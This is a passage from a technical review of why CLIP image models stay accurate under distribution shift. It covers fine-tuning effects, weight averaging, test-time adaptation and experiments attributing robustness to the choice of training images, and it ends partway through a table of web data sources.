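Training on ImageNet may reduce CLIP's robustness by destroying general features that CLIP learned from the web, or by teaching it to rely on patterns peculiar to ImageNet. The linear probe cannot have destroyed any features, because it left the encoder unchanged and changed only how the classifier weighs them. If CLIP's vectors encode both a lemon and the blue plate under it, a probe will give weight to the plate whenever that helps on ImageNet, while the zero-shot class vector for "lemon" is not fitted to ImageNet in this way.

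The probe could also have learned something less worrying, such as how ImageNet's annotators distinguished between two similar classes. That would help on ImageNetV2 too, but not much on sketches.

### Effective robustness rises before it fades

Andreassen and colleagues asked the same question about networks trained without captions. Most of their models were BiT networks, Google's large image classifiers, the biggest of which was pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images. They fine-tuned these networks on ImageNet and measured effective robustness after every pass through the data. They did the same with smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-10.1, a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set, as the shifted data.

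In both cases effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then faded. Networks that started from random weights never rose much above the trend line. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Accuracy on the shifted images kept rising as this advantage faded, but more slowly than the trend line predicts for the same gain on ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy, by contrast, fell on several shifted sets. This may be because a BiT network has to learn ImageNet's classes during fine-tuning, whereas CLIP can already name them and so has more accuracy to lose.

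Several things predicted how high the peak would be:

- **Pretraining data.** Larger and more varied datasets gave higher peaks, up to a plateau. Andreassen and colleagues suspect that the plateau arose because they kept the number of training steps fixed.
- **Model size.** Larger networks peaked higher.
- **Intermediate training.** A network that trained on the full ImageNet collection and then on the usual 1,000 classes had about 1 point less effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 than one that skipped the second stage.
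- **Difficulty of the fine-tuning images.** The 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak than 5,000 random ones, but lower final accuracy.

The learning rate, the loss function and the choice between training the last layer and training the whole network made little difference.

Andreassen and colleagues also tested a JFT-trained network without fine-tuning, by matching its own classes to ImageNet's. It was about 5 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but had as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2. This result partly answers the question Radford and colleagues had put to the builders of other large models, by showing that at least one of those models was also more robust before fine-tuning.

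Robust models also make different mistakes from standard ones. Every standard model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, but the best JFT-trained network correctly classified 10% of these at its peak, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The team looked through the 237 images that the JFT-trained network got right and found no pattern in them.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether effective robustness fades during fine-tuning because the network forgets its earlier training. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than without them. This counts against simple forgetting as the explanation, although a small network learning ten classes is quite different from CLIP.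 Keeping ImageNet's 1,000 output classes during fine-tuning did not help preserve robustness either, nor did changing the difficulty of the images over time.

### Training the last layer first

Fine-tuning usually adds a new last layer, with random or zero weights, and then trains all the layers together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this reduces robustness because the other layers start changing before the last layer has been trained.

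A small invented example shows how. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network computes

output = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ form the feature and v is the last layer. Pretraining has found the right feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the only thing missing is v = 2. In the fine-tuning images, x₂ is always zero. In the shifted images it is not.

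A linear probe keeps the feature and learns v = 2, which is correct for every image. Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes both v and b₁, because both changes reduce the error on the training images. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in those images and b₂ therefore has no effect on the error. With very small steps, gradient descent also keeps v² − b₁² constant, here at −1. Training stops when v · b₁ = 2, which happens at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The network then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the training images but wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The features change for inputs like the training data but not for other inputs, and the last layer fits only the features that changed.

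They prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted data vary in directions that the training data lack, fine-tuning does worse than a linear probe under shift throughout training, so stopping early does not solve the problem. They also fine-tune a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet, because real networks are not linear.

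| Test set | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 45.7% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 70.6% | 52.4% |

Full fine-tuning is more accurate than a linear probe on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but much less accurate elsewhere. Across ten shifts, including animals, satellite images and drawings, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and the probe 66.2%. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

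Their remedy is to fit a linear probe first, then use it as the last layer when fine-tuning the whole network. In the example above, fine-tuning would start from v = 2, where the error is already zero, so the weights would not change. In the experiments, this two-step method matched full fine-tuning on ImageNet and averaged 68.9% accuracy across the ten shifts, better than linear probing or full fine-tuning alone.

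The direct evidence for distortion is mixed. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of animal pictures. The features of images like those in the training set moved by 0.0188 on average, and those of other species by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about 13%. The remedy had a much clearer effect, moving the features of both kinds of image nearly 20 times less than full fine-tuning did.

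### Averaging two sets of weights

A random last layer cannot be the whole problem, because CLIP has a good one from the start. Wortsman and colleagues began fine-tuning from the class vectors of the text encoder, and CLIP still lost accuracy on four of five shifted sets. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, comes after fine-tuning. Let θ₀ be all the weights of zero-shot CLIP and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. The new model takes a weighted average of each pair of weights:

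θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, the zero-shot model, to 1, the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when there is no reason to prefer another value. The mixed model is a single network, so it needs no more compute to run than CLIP itself. The following results from Wortsman and colleagues are for the best CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The zero-shot scores are from their own run and differ slightly from OpenAI's.

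| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every test, so it has no trade-off in accuracy. By the ImageNetV2 trend line above, however, zero-shot CLIP is 5.8 points more accurate than predicted, the averaged model is 1.8 points more accurate, and the fine-tuned model is 0.1 points less accurate. Averaging therefore raises relative robustness above CLIP's but keeps about a third of CLIP's effective robustness on this test.

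WiSE-FT also makes accuracy under shift much less sensitive to the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues found that, without averaging, two learning rates, one ten times the other, gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who looked only at ImageNet could not tell which model was more robust. On six other shifts, including satellite photographs, wildlife cameras and video frames, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned one by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points in-distribution. Averaging also improved the accuracy of Google's BASIC under shift by more than 7 points.

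It is surprising that averaging the weights works, because averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually gives a network that does no better than chance. Fine-tuning, however, starts from CLIP's weights and seems to stay in a region where averages of the original and fine-tuned weights also give good networks. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact reason open. They have a clearer account for the linear probe, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores. Zero-shot CLIP and the probe make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles better. On most shifted sets, when the two disagree, the averaged classifier's prediction matches zero-shot CLIP's more often than the probe's.

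The method depends on both of these conditions. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, a 2023 paper that fine-tunes CLIP on partly masked images, found that a middle value of α was no longer close to the best, perhaps because training on masked images moves the weights out of the shared region. The zero-shot model must also be worth averaging with. *Interpreting CLIP* tested weaker CLIP models trained on about 12 to 15 million images and found that accuracy under shift rose all the way to the fine-tuned end.

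### What changes inside the encoder

*Interpreting CLIP* compares the image encoders of 39 models to see what the robust ones have in common. One candidate is the outlier feature, an entry in an image's vector that is far larger than the others. The paper detects outlier features with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised entries. Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed numbers and much higher when a few entries dominate. Many robust zero-shot CLIP models had high kurtosis, and no non-robust model did. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed the outliers. When the researchers used the WiSE-FT formula to move from zero-shot to fine-tuned weights in small steps, kurtosis and effective robustness fell together in the OpenAI and LAION models.

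This makes kurtosis a convenient warning sign, since computing it requires no shifted test images. It does not mean that outlier features are the source of robustness, because the fine-tuned models had none and nearly all still kept part of their effective robustness, averaged over five shifted test sets.

Fine-tuning also changed what the features represented. In OpenAI's two smaller vision transformers, the direction that mattered most for classification responded to textures such as "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, the most important direction responded to a martial arts gym in one model and a tennis court in the other. Depending on the architecture, zero-shot encoders represented 77 to 105 concepts that neither the fine-tuned encoders nor those trained only on ImageNet did. Fine-tuned encoders did not always gain many of the concepts found only in ImageNet-trained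 ones.

Fine-tuning removes general features, but it is less certain that losing them is what reduces CLIP's robustness, because *Interpreting CLIP* also found models with many concepts and no robustness. The best evidence comes from comparing the linear probe, which leaves the encoder alone, with full fine-tuning, which changes it. In the runs by Wortsman and colleagues, the probe lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points and full fine-tuning lowered it by 9.2. On ImageNet-A, the drops were 1.6 and 12.3 points. Most of the drop on these sets therefore came with the changes to the encoder. On ImageNetV2, however, the probe alone brought effective robustness down to about zero, so there was no further loss that damaged features could explain.

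Both explanations seem to be right, but for different tests. A classifier fitted to ImageNet comes to depend on patterns specific to ImageNet, even with perfect features, and changing the encoder hurts performance further on images that look unlike ImageNet's. Nobody in these studies identified which patterns the classifier picks up, so the blue plate example remains a guess.

### Later methods and adaptation at test time

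FLYP, one of many other ways to fine-tune CLIP, keeps the contrastive loss from pretraining instead of the usual classification loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which extends the idea to adversarial attacks, reports that FLYP outperforms methods that use the classification loss directly. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares FLYP with older methods on ViT-B/16.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | FLYP |
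|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% | 48.1% |

WiSE-FT recovers most of the accuracy that plain fine-tuning loses, but it remains 2.5 points below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. It had no such shortfall with the largest CLIP model, so model size probably matters. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) also found that no earlier method fully restored pretrained models' accuracy under shift across different architectures. Its own method, which limits changes in what the network computes, reached 52.2% under shift on the smaller ViT-B/32, compared with at most 50.1% for competing methods. In September 2026, *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt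 Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* reported that existing methods still gradually lose accuracy under shift as fine-tuning continues, and claimed to avoid this.

Test-time adaptation avoids labelled images altogether and adjusts CLIP to the test images as they arrive. TPT, an early version, makes many altered copies of each test image, for instance by cropping it, and keeps the copies on which CLIP is most confident. It averages CLIP's probabilities pₖ over these copies and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy

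H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

which is low when one class gets most of the probability. It then classifies the image and resets the prompt before the next one.

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20 such methods on ViT-B/16 under the same conditions. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 57.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The best method, TPS, which learns a small correction to each class vector, averaged 63.0%. TPS also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 70.3%. Measured against the trend line above, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 6.4 points, only slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 7.1.

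TPS raised the average on the four shifted sets by 5.8 points. Fine-tuning with WiSE-FT raised it by 2.4 in the table above, from a slightly higher starting point. But WiSE-FT gained 14 points on ImageNet, while TPS gained fewer than 4. Fine-tuning on labelled images remains the better choice if most of the images in use will resemble them.

Much of the improvement from test-time adaptation may have little to do with learning. ZERO, which changes no weights and takes a vote among CLIP's confident predictions on copies of an image, averaged 60.9%. Two of the methods did worse than CLIP without adaptation, and none was best on every kind of shift. TPT also depends on being reset between images. When Huang and colleagues let its changes carry over from one image to the next, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because each update built on the errors of the previous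 ones.

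## The 2022 experiments on the cause of CLIP's robustness

Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes much of CLIP's effective robustness, so CLIP must have gained it from its original training or from the way it classifies without labelled examples. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier that might explain it: the number of training images, the kind of training images, captions in place of labels, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which matches each image with its own caption. They left out architecture and model size because Radford and colleagues had already found that neither affected CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of training images accounts for almost the whole gain.

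They ruled out the number of images as the cause without a new experiment. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had shown that a network trained on a random part of a dataset is less accurate but stays on the same trend line. The size of CLIP's dataset can therefore explain its high accuracy on ImageNet, but not its position above the line. This argument assumes that the extra images are similar in kind to the rest. In practice, collecting more images from the web usually adds new kinds of image too.

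### Captions and labels on the same images

CLIP and the ImageNet networks learned from different images as well as different text, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Fang and colleagues needed one set of images with both captions and labels. ImageNet's standard release has no captions, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and a 2011 release lists the web address of every image. Using these addresses, they found 642,147 Flickr images in 999 of the usual 1,000 classes ("teddy bear" had none) and retrieved the text the photographers had posted. They then removed images outside the standard training set and texts with profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, each with its ImageNet label and its original title, description and tags.

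These texts are much like the captions that CLIP learned from. For example, one picture of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night", a long description and tags such as "phone" and "telephone". About 90% of the texts are in English, and 94% of them contain the name of the image's class.

Fang and colleagues trained the same image encoder, a ResNet-50, in two ways. One version learned from captions, using a text encoder and the contrastive loss, as CLIP does. The other learned from class labels, using a last layer with one output per class. Both trained on the same images, so any difference in effective robustness would have to come from the captions or the loss. The two versions also used different optimisers and numbers of passes through the data, but in Miller and colleagues' experiments such settings moved models along the line rather than off it.

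Labels were much easier to learn from than captions. With all the images, the label-trained network reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet, and the caption-trained one reached 31.5%. Fang and colleagues also trained networks with labels on random subsets of the dataset. These networks can be compared fairly with the caption-trained ones because their accuracy is similar.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
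|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Captions, with CLIP's own text encoder | 38.3% | 30.2% | 15.5% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| Labels, 60% of the images | 41.2% | 33.0% | 16.7% | 7.2% | 11.2% |

The network trained on captions alone scores between its two label-trained neighbours on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, slightly below both on sketches, and slightly above both on ObjectNet. Captions may therefore help with ObjectNet's odd angles and backgrounds, but only by about 2 points, whereas OpenAI's best CLIP model beat a ResNet-101 by nearly 40 points on that dataset. The caption-trained and label-trained networks in these experiments all stay near the ImageNet trend line.

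Half a million captions may be too few to learn language from, and OpenAI's text encoder had learned from 400 million. Fang and colleagues therefore loaded the text encoder of an OpenAI CLIP model and trained only the image encoder from scratch. This raised accuracy on ImageNet to 38.3%, but the network was still no more robust than label-trained networks of the same accuracy, as the table shows. When they trained the text encoder too, accuracy was 35.6%, again with no added effective robustness. CLIP gets its class vectors from the text encoder, so the network classifies images using what OpenAI's encoder learned about language. This was not enough to produce CLIP's robustness when the image encoder had been trained only on ImageNet's images.

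In another test, they replaced each caption with a template such as "a photo of a payphone". The text now contained no more information than the label, so any difference from ordinary label training had to come from the contrastive loss. The network reached 50.5% on ImageNet, close to the 48.7% from label training, and was no more robust. On the full ImageNet training set, the same method gave 76.6%, compared with 77.2% for a standard ResNet-50. Adding the real captions in various ways changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

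### Flickr images with few of their captions

The ImageNet-Captions results show that captions do not make a network robust if its images come from ImageNet, but they leave open whether other images would make it robust without captions. Fang and colleagues tested this with YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. Models trained on it with CLIP's method lie above the ImageNet trend line, though they are far less accurate than OpenAI's models.

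Their alternative starts with SimCLR, which uses no text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to recognise which copies belong together. The network learns features from all the images in YFCC-15M, but not the names of the objects in them.

To teach the network ImageNet's classes, Fang and colleagues searched the images' titles and descriptions for the class names and their synonyms. They kept only the images whose text matched exactly one class, labelled each with that class, and discarded the text. For example, a caption about the ruins of an abbey and the church behind them yields the label "church". They then fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on the resulting 1,694,125 labelled images, or 11.4% of the dataset.

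This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A model with the same image encoder, trained with CLIP's method on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet networks.

The result is surprising given how poor the labels were. They came from a text search, which can match "church" when the church is only in the story behind the picture. One class had 280,351 images, another had one, and 47, including harp and acorn squash, had none. The team had to sample the classes evenly and stop after a single pass through the data. In an earlier version of the recipe, accuracy fell from 32.1% after one pass to 27.1% after five, probably because the network began to memorise wrong labels. SimCLR was also essential, since training on the labelled images without it gave at most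 5.7% accuracy in the team's trials.

The method uses some language, since its labels come from captions, but it does not learn from sentences, and it ignores the text for nearly 90% of the images. Fang and colleagues concluded that language matters indirectly, because captions let researchers train on a huge range of images that nobody has sorted into classes, and those images make the model robust.

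Both of the datasets Fang and colleagues compared come from Flickr, so the website cannot explain the difference between them. ImageNet's builders searched for particular objects and had annotators keep the pictures that showed them, while YFCC-15M includes almost any photograph with English text. Image selection is therefore the most likely cause, although Fang and colleagues did not test this directly.

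Their YFCC network also helps explain why CLIP loses so much of its effective robustness when it is given a linear probe. Both models have an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images. But the probe is trained on ImageNet, while the last layer of the YFCC network is trained on YFCC-15M, and that network keeps its robustness. The loss therefore seems to come from training on labelled images that share ImageNet's peculiarities, rather than from training on labels in itself.

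### Prompts and random guessing

CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers at test time by using written descriptions of the classes. To find out whether the wording makes CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of prompts on a trained model. They used OpenAI's templates, bare class names, and class names combined with one to ten random words. They also varied the source of the class names, the number of synonyms, and the number of templates (1 to 80).

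Prompt wording had a large effect on accuracy. Some of the worse prompts raised effective robustness, but only in the way that random guessing can, as Miller and colleagues had pointed out. A random guess among 1,000 classes is right about 0.1% of the time on any test set, so a shift in the images cannot lower its accuracy.

Suppose the best CLIP model guesses at random on one image in five. The predictions below come from the ImageNetV2 trend line of Andreassen and colleagues:

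| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2% | 70.1% | 64.2% | +5.9 |
| CLIP with 20% random guesses | 61.0% | 56.1% | 48.1% | +8.0 |

CLIP's accuracy falls by a fifth on both tests, but its predicted accuracy on the shifted test falls by a quarter. Its effective robustness therefore rises by about 2 points, even though it does worse on both tests. Fang and colleagues found that changing the prompt had about the same effect as mixing in a random classifier on most of the shifted sets. Good prompts make CLIP more accurate, but they do not explain why it is more accurate under shift than predicted.

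### Contrastive training without captions

The contrastive loss was the last of the five candidates. The test with templates had already shown that this loss adds no robustness when the captions contain only class names. Fang and colleagues also looked at models pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam, SwAV and other methods that learn by comparing images with each other. The methods differ in how they alter the images and in what they compare, but all the models had little or no effective robustness.

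Masked autoencoders (MAEs) learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, without contrasting examples. MAE models trained on ImageNet had more effective robustness than the contrastive ones, though much less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues could not explain this gain. It is a small exception to their conclusion, because it came from the training method while the images stayed the same.

### Different images or more diverse images

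The experiments show that replacing ImageNet's images with other images can move a model above the trend line. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to a "more diverse" training distribution, but they neither measured diversity nor varied it on its own. YFCC-15M is probably more diverse than ImageNet, but its classes are also less balanced, its images are less carefully chosen, and it may contain more images like those in the shifted test sets. Any of these differences could raise effective robustness.

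Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied some of these properties separately. In one comparison, they pretrained networks on a quarter of ImageNet's classes with four times as many images per class, keeping the total number of images the same. After fine-tuning, these networks were as robust as those pretrained on more classes. Robustness depended mainly on the amount of pretraining data and little on the variety of images and classes.

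This is evidence against a simple link between diversity and robustness, but not directly against the explanation for CLIP. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned their networks and mostly tested them on photographs from wildlife cameras, whereas CLIP is most robust without fine-tuning. Their finding on quantity also doesn't contradict the subset experiments, which changed the size of a dataset from the same source as the in-distribution test, while Ramanujan and colleagues changed the amount of data from a different source.

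The evidence for diversity of style is stronger. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other kinds of image. Ordinary label-trained classifiers also became more robust as the training set covered more kinds. The useful kind of diversity may therefore depend on the shift. A wide range of styles can help with sketches and paintings, while more classes may do nothing for photographs from a new camera.

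### Tests at higher accuracy

Fang and colleagues worked with small models that had low accuracy. None of the caption-trained networks in their two main comparisons reached 40% on ImageNet, about half of what OpenAI's best model achieves. Their conclusion applies to that model only if one assumes that the trend lines continue unchanged. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, objected that this assumption may fail when the training loss changes, even if the data stay the same.

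They compared caption training with label training on several web datasets, again finding labels by searching the captions for class names. The label-trained networks were sometimes more robust on LAION, a public collection of web images with their alt texts, and on CC-12M, a similar set, but they were always less robust on YFCC. When both methods used the same 2.2 million YFCC images, the caption-trained network scored 16.7% on ImageNet and averaged 10.8% on four shifted sets, while the label-trained one scored 15.1% and 8.4%. The caption-trained network led by 1.6 points on ImageNet and by 2.4 points under shift, which suggests a real, if small, advantage for captions on this dataset.

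The choice of images had a larger effect. A network trained on captions from 2 million random YFCC images scored 11.9% on ImageNet and 5.4% under shift. Training the same way on the 2.2 million images whose captions named a class doubled accuracy under shift. This supports the idea that captions help find good training images.

To compare the methods at higher accuracy, Feuer and colleagues built CaptionNet, a dataset of images from 100 ImageNet classes with both captions and labels. With fewer classes, even small datasets can produce accurate networks. They started with ImageNet-100, a set of 124,000 mostly Flickr images, and added several hundred thousand images from YFCC or LAION.

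| Training images | Captions: ImageNet-100 | Captions: under shift | Labels: ImageNet-100 | Labels: under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 80.1% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet-100 and YFCC | 63.7% | 25.4% | 77.3% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION | 58.3% | 31.7% | 81.1% | 43.8% |

The images from LAION hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet-100, but they raised accuracy under shift by 10.0 points with captions and 10.5 points with labels. Images from YFCC gave a much smaller gain under shift with either method. The gain therefore depended on the source of the extra images and hardly on the training method. This is some of the best evidence for the main conclusion of Fang and colleagues, although the paper that reports it was written to qualify that conclusion.

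The captions in CaptionNet also contain many words besides the class names. When Feuer and colleagues removed every word except class names and prompts from the captions of ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and accuracy under shift fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. The removed words had therefore helped the network learn. But because the two accuracies fell by similar proportions, the benefit looks more like relative robustness than effective robustness, as it did with larger training sets.

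In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), the group trained a ResNet-50 with labels on 2.4 million images for the same 100 classes. It reached 92.7% accuracy on ImageNet-100 and averaged 70.2% under shift. The 2022 paper lists 90.0% and 70.7% for a CLIP model trained on 400 million images. For these classes, the ResNet-50 roughly matched CLIP's accuracy under shift with less than 1% as many images.

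The same study also shows how much the choice of training images affects robustness. It compared two ResNet-50 networks trained without captions on about the same number of images. The one trained on the 1.2 million images of the full ImageNet set scored 95.6% on ImageNet-style images of the 100 classes but only 50.5% under shift. The one trained on images from the mixed collection scored lower on the ImageNet-style images, at 90.8%, but 15 points higher under shift, at 65.5%.

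These results warrant some caution. The 100 classes all have many captioned images, and only 35 of them occur in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The LAION images had also been filtered using CLIP to check that image and text matched, so the data that made the competing model robust was partly selected using CLIP. Feuer and colleagues add that image-text training may have an advantage above 400 million images, where they found too few comparable models to tell.

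They also dispute that only the data matter. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, VOLO, a recent transformer, averaged 55.0% on sketches, while VGG-16, a network from 2014, averaged 25.1%. But these are plain accuracies, without the trend line's prediction subtracted. VOLO is also much more accurate on ordinary images, so the line would predict part of its lead on sketches.

### When captions help

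Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP training with SimCLR as evenly as they could, using the same images, ResNet-50 architecture and image augmentations for both. They then fitted linear probes to each model's features for other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, birds and food, and averaged the accuracies.

Captions helped only under certain conditions. On COCO, a set of about 120,000 images with careful descriptions written by paid workers, CLIP training averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. Each COCO image has five captions, and choosing one at random each time raised CLIP's average to 61.3%. With 100,000 images from YFCC, CLIP training reached only 34.7%, compared with 55.5% for SimCLR.

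The YFCC captions come from Flickr users, who tend not to describe what their photographs show. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced these captions with descriptions from BLIP, an automatic captioning model, CLIP's average rose from 34.7% to 54.8%. Using ten BLIP captions per image raised it to 59.1%. A large dataset also compensated for poor captions. Above about 500,000 YFCC images, CLIP training outperformed SimCLR, which gained little from additional images.

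These results do not contradict Fang and colleagues, and Santurkar and colleagues call the two studies complementary. A linear probe is trained on labelled images from each new task, so its accuracy measures how useful the features are, not how well a classifier performs on images unlike its training data. A model can therefore have better features and still lie on the same trend line. However, Fang and colleagues used only Flickr captions, which are among the least descriptive, so their experiments could not show what better captions would do.

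Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, disagree with Fang and colleagues more directly. They prove that contrastive training with detailed captions can make a classifier more robust than training on the same images with labels. In their simplest setting, the two classes are cows (y = 1) and some other animal (y = −1), and each image consists of two numbers. z_animal describes the animal and varies around y with variance σ², while z_background describes the background and varies much less. The background matches the class, as when a cow stands on grass, in a share p of the training images, where p is close to 1. In the test images, the background is unrelated to the class.

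A label-trained classifier prefers the background, because grass looks much the same everywhere and cows do not. The proof shows that it gets at most two thirds of the test images right, and at most one third of those with the wrong background. Contrastive training also has to match each cow with its own caption and not with another cow's, so it gains from learning how cows differ. For a simplified linear version of CLIP, the score of an image for class y′ is approximately

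score(y′) ≈ y′ · [(1 + σ²) · z_animal + (2p − 1) · z_background]

When σ² = 1 and p is almost 1, a typical cow on sand, with z_animal = 1 and z_background = −1, scores 2 − 1 = 1 for "cow" and −1 for the other class, so the model classifies it correctly. If the captions mention only "cow" and "grass" and never the look of a particular cow, the σ² term disappears and both scores are zero, so neither class is favored. With detailed captions and σ² = 1, the model classifies at least 81% of the test images correctly, while no classifier could exceed 85%.

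Captions can also help by describing things outside an image's main class. If every photo in the "tree" class shows green leaves, a label-trained network may take green to be part of being a tree. Bare trees in the background of wolf photos could correct this, but the label "wolf" does not mention them, whereas a caption might. Xue and colleagues model this with 2m classes and a misleading feature α times as strong as the real one. In images of other classes, both features appear at a fraction β of their usual strength. If captions mention each feature beyond the main one with probability π, zero-shot accuracy under shift is 100% when

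π > ((1 + β)α² − 1 + β) / ((1 − β)β²(m − 1))

and at most 50% when π is below this threshold. With 202 classes, α = 2 and β = 0.5, captions have to mention at least 44% of the other features. If the captions are only labels, π is zero and there is no gain. This agrees with the template experiment of Fang and colleagues, in which contrastive training on class names was no more robust than ordinary classification.

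The proofs establish that captions can add robustness, but not that they did so for OpenAI's CLIP. They assume that captions describe what is in the picture, and they give little indication of how far web captions do so. Xue and colleagues also ran small experiments, which suggest that captions can add robustness. In one, a network classified handwritten digits whose background colour almost always matched their class in training, and the captions were simulated. In another, they trained small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, using COCO and a set of web images. CLIP training was more robust than label training relative to its accuracy, but it was less accurate without the shift, so the two had similar accuracy under shift. Xue and colleagues expect a clearer advantage with more data, but these experiments do not test that.

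Later comparisons on matched images suggest that any such advantage is small. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, which uses no text, by training both on the same images. Their robustness was comparable, but CLIP was better at telling similar classes apart. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* found that CLIP was slightly but consistently more robust than label-trained classifiers and suggested that richer captions might be the reason. The difference was clearer when a model had seen a class and a style in training, but never together. When a style was missing from training, label-trained classifiers sometimes did as well as CLIP.

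## Data sources, data quantity and CLIP's larger successors

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, some image collections should produce more robustness than others. Fang and colleagues had compared only two datasets, both from Flickr. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six web sources. They trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image encoder on each source, and varied the amount of data and the training settings to get a trend line for each source rather than a single score.

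| Source | Content | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr photographs with titles or descriptions | 15 million |
| LAION | Web images with alt texts, filtered with an OpenAI CLIP model | 15 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Web images with alt texts | 12 million |
| RedCaps | Posts from 350 hand-picked Reddit communities, mostly photographs | 12 million |
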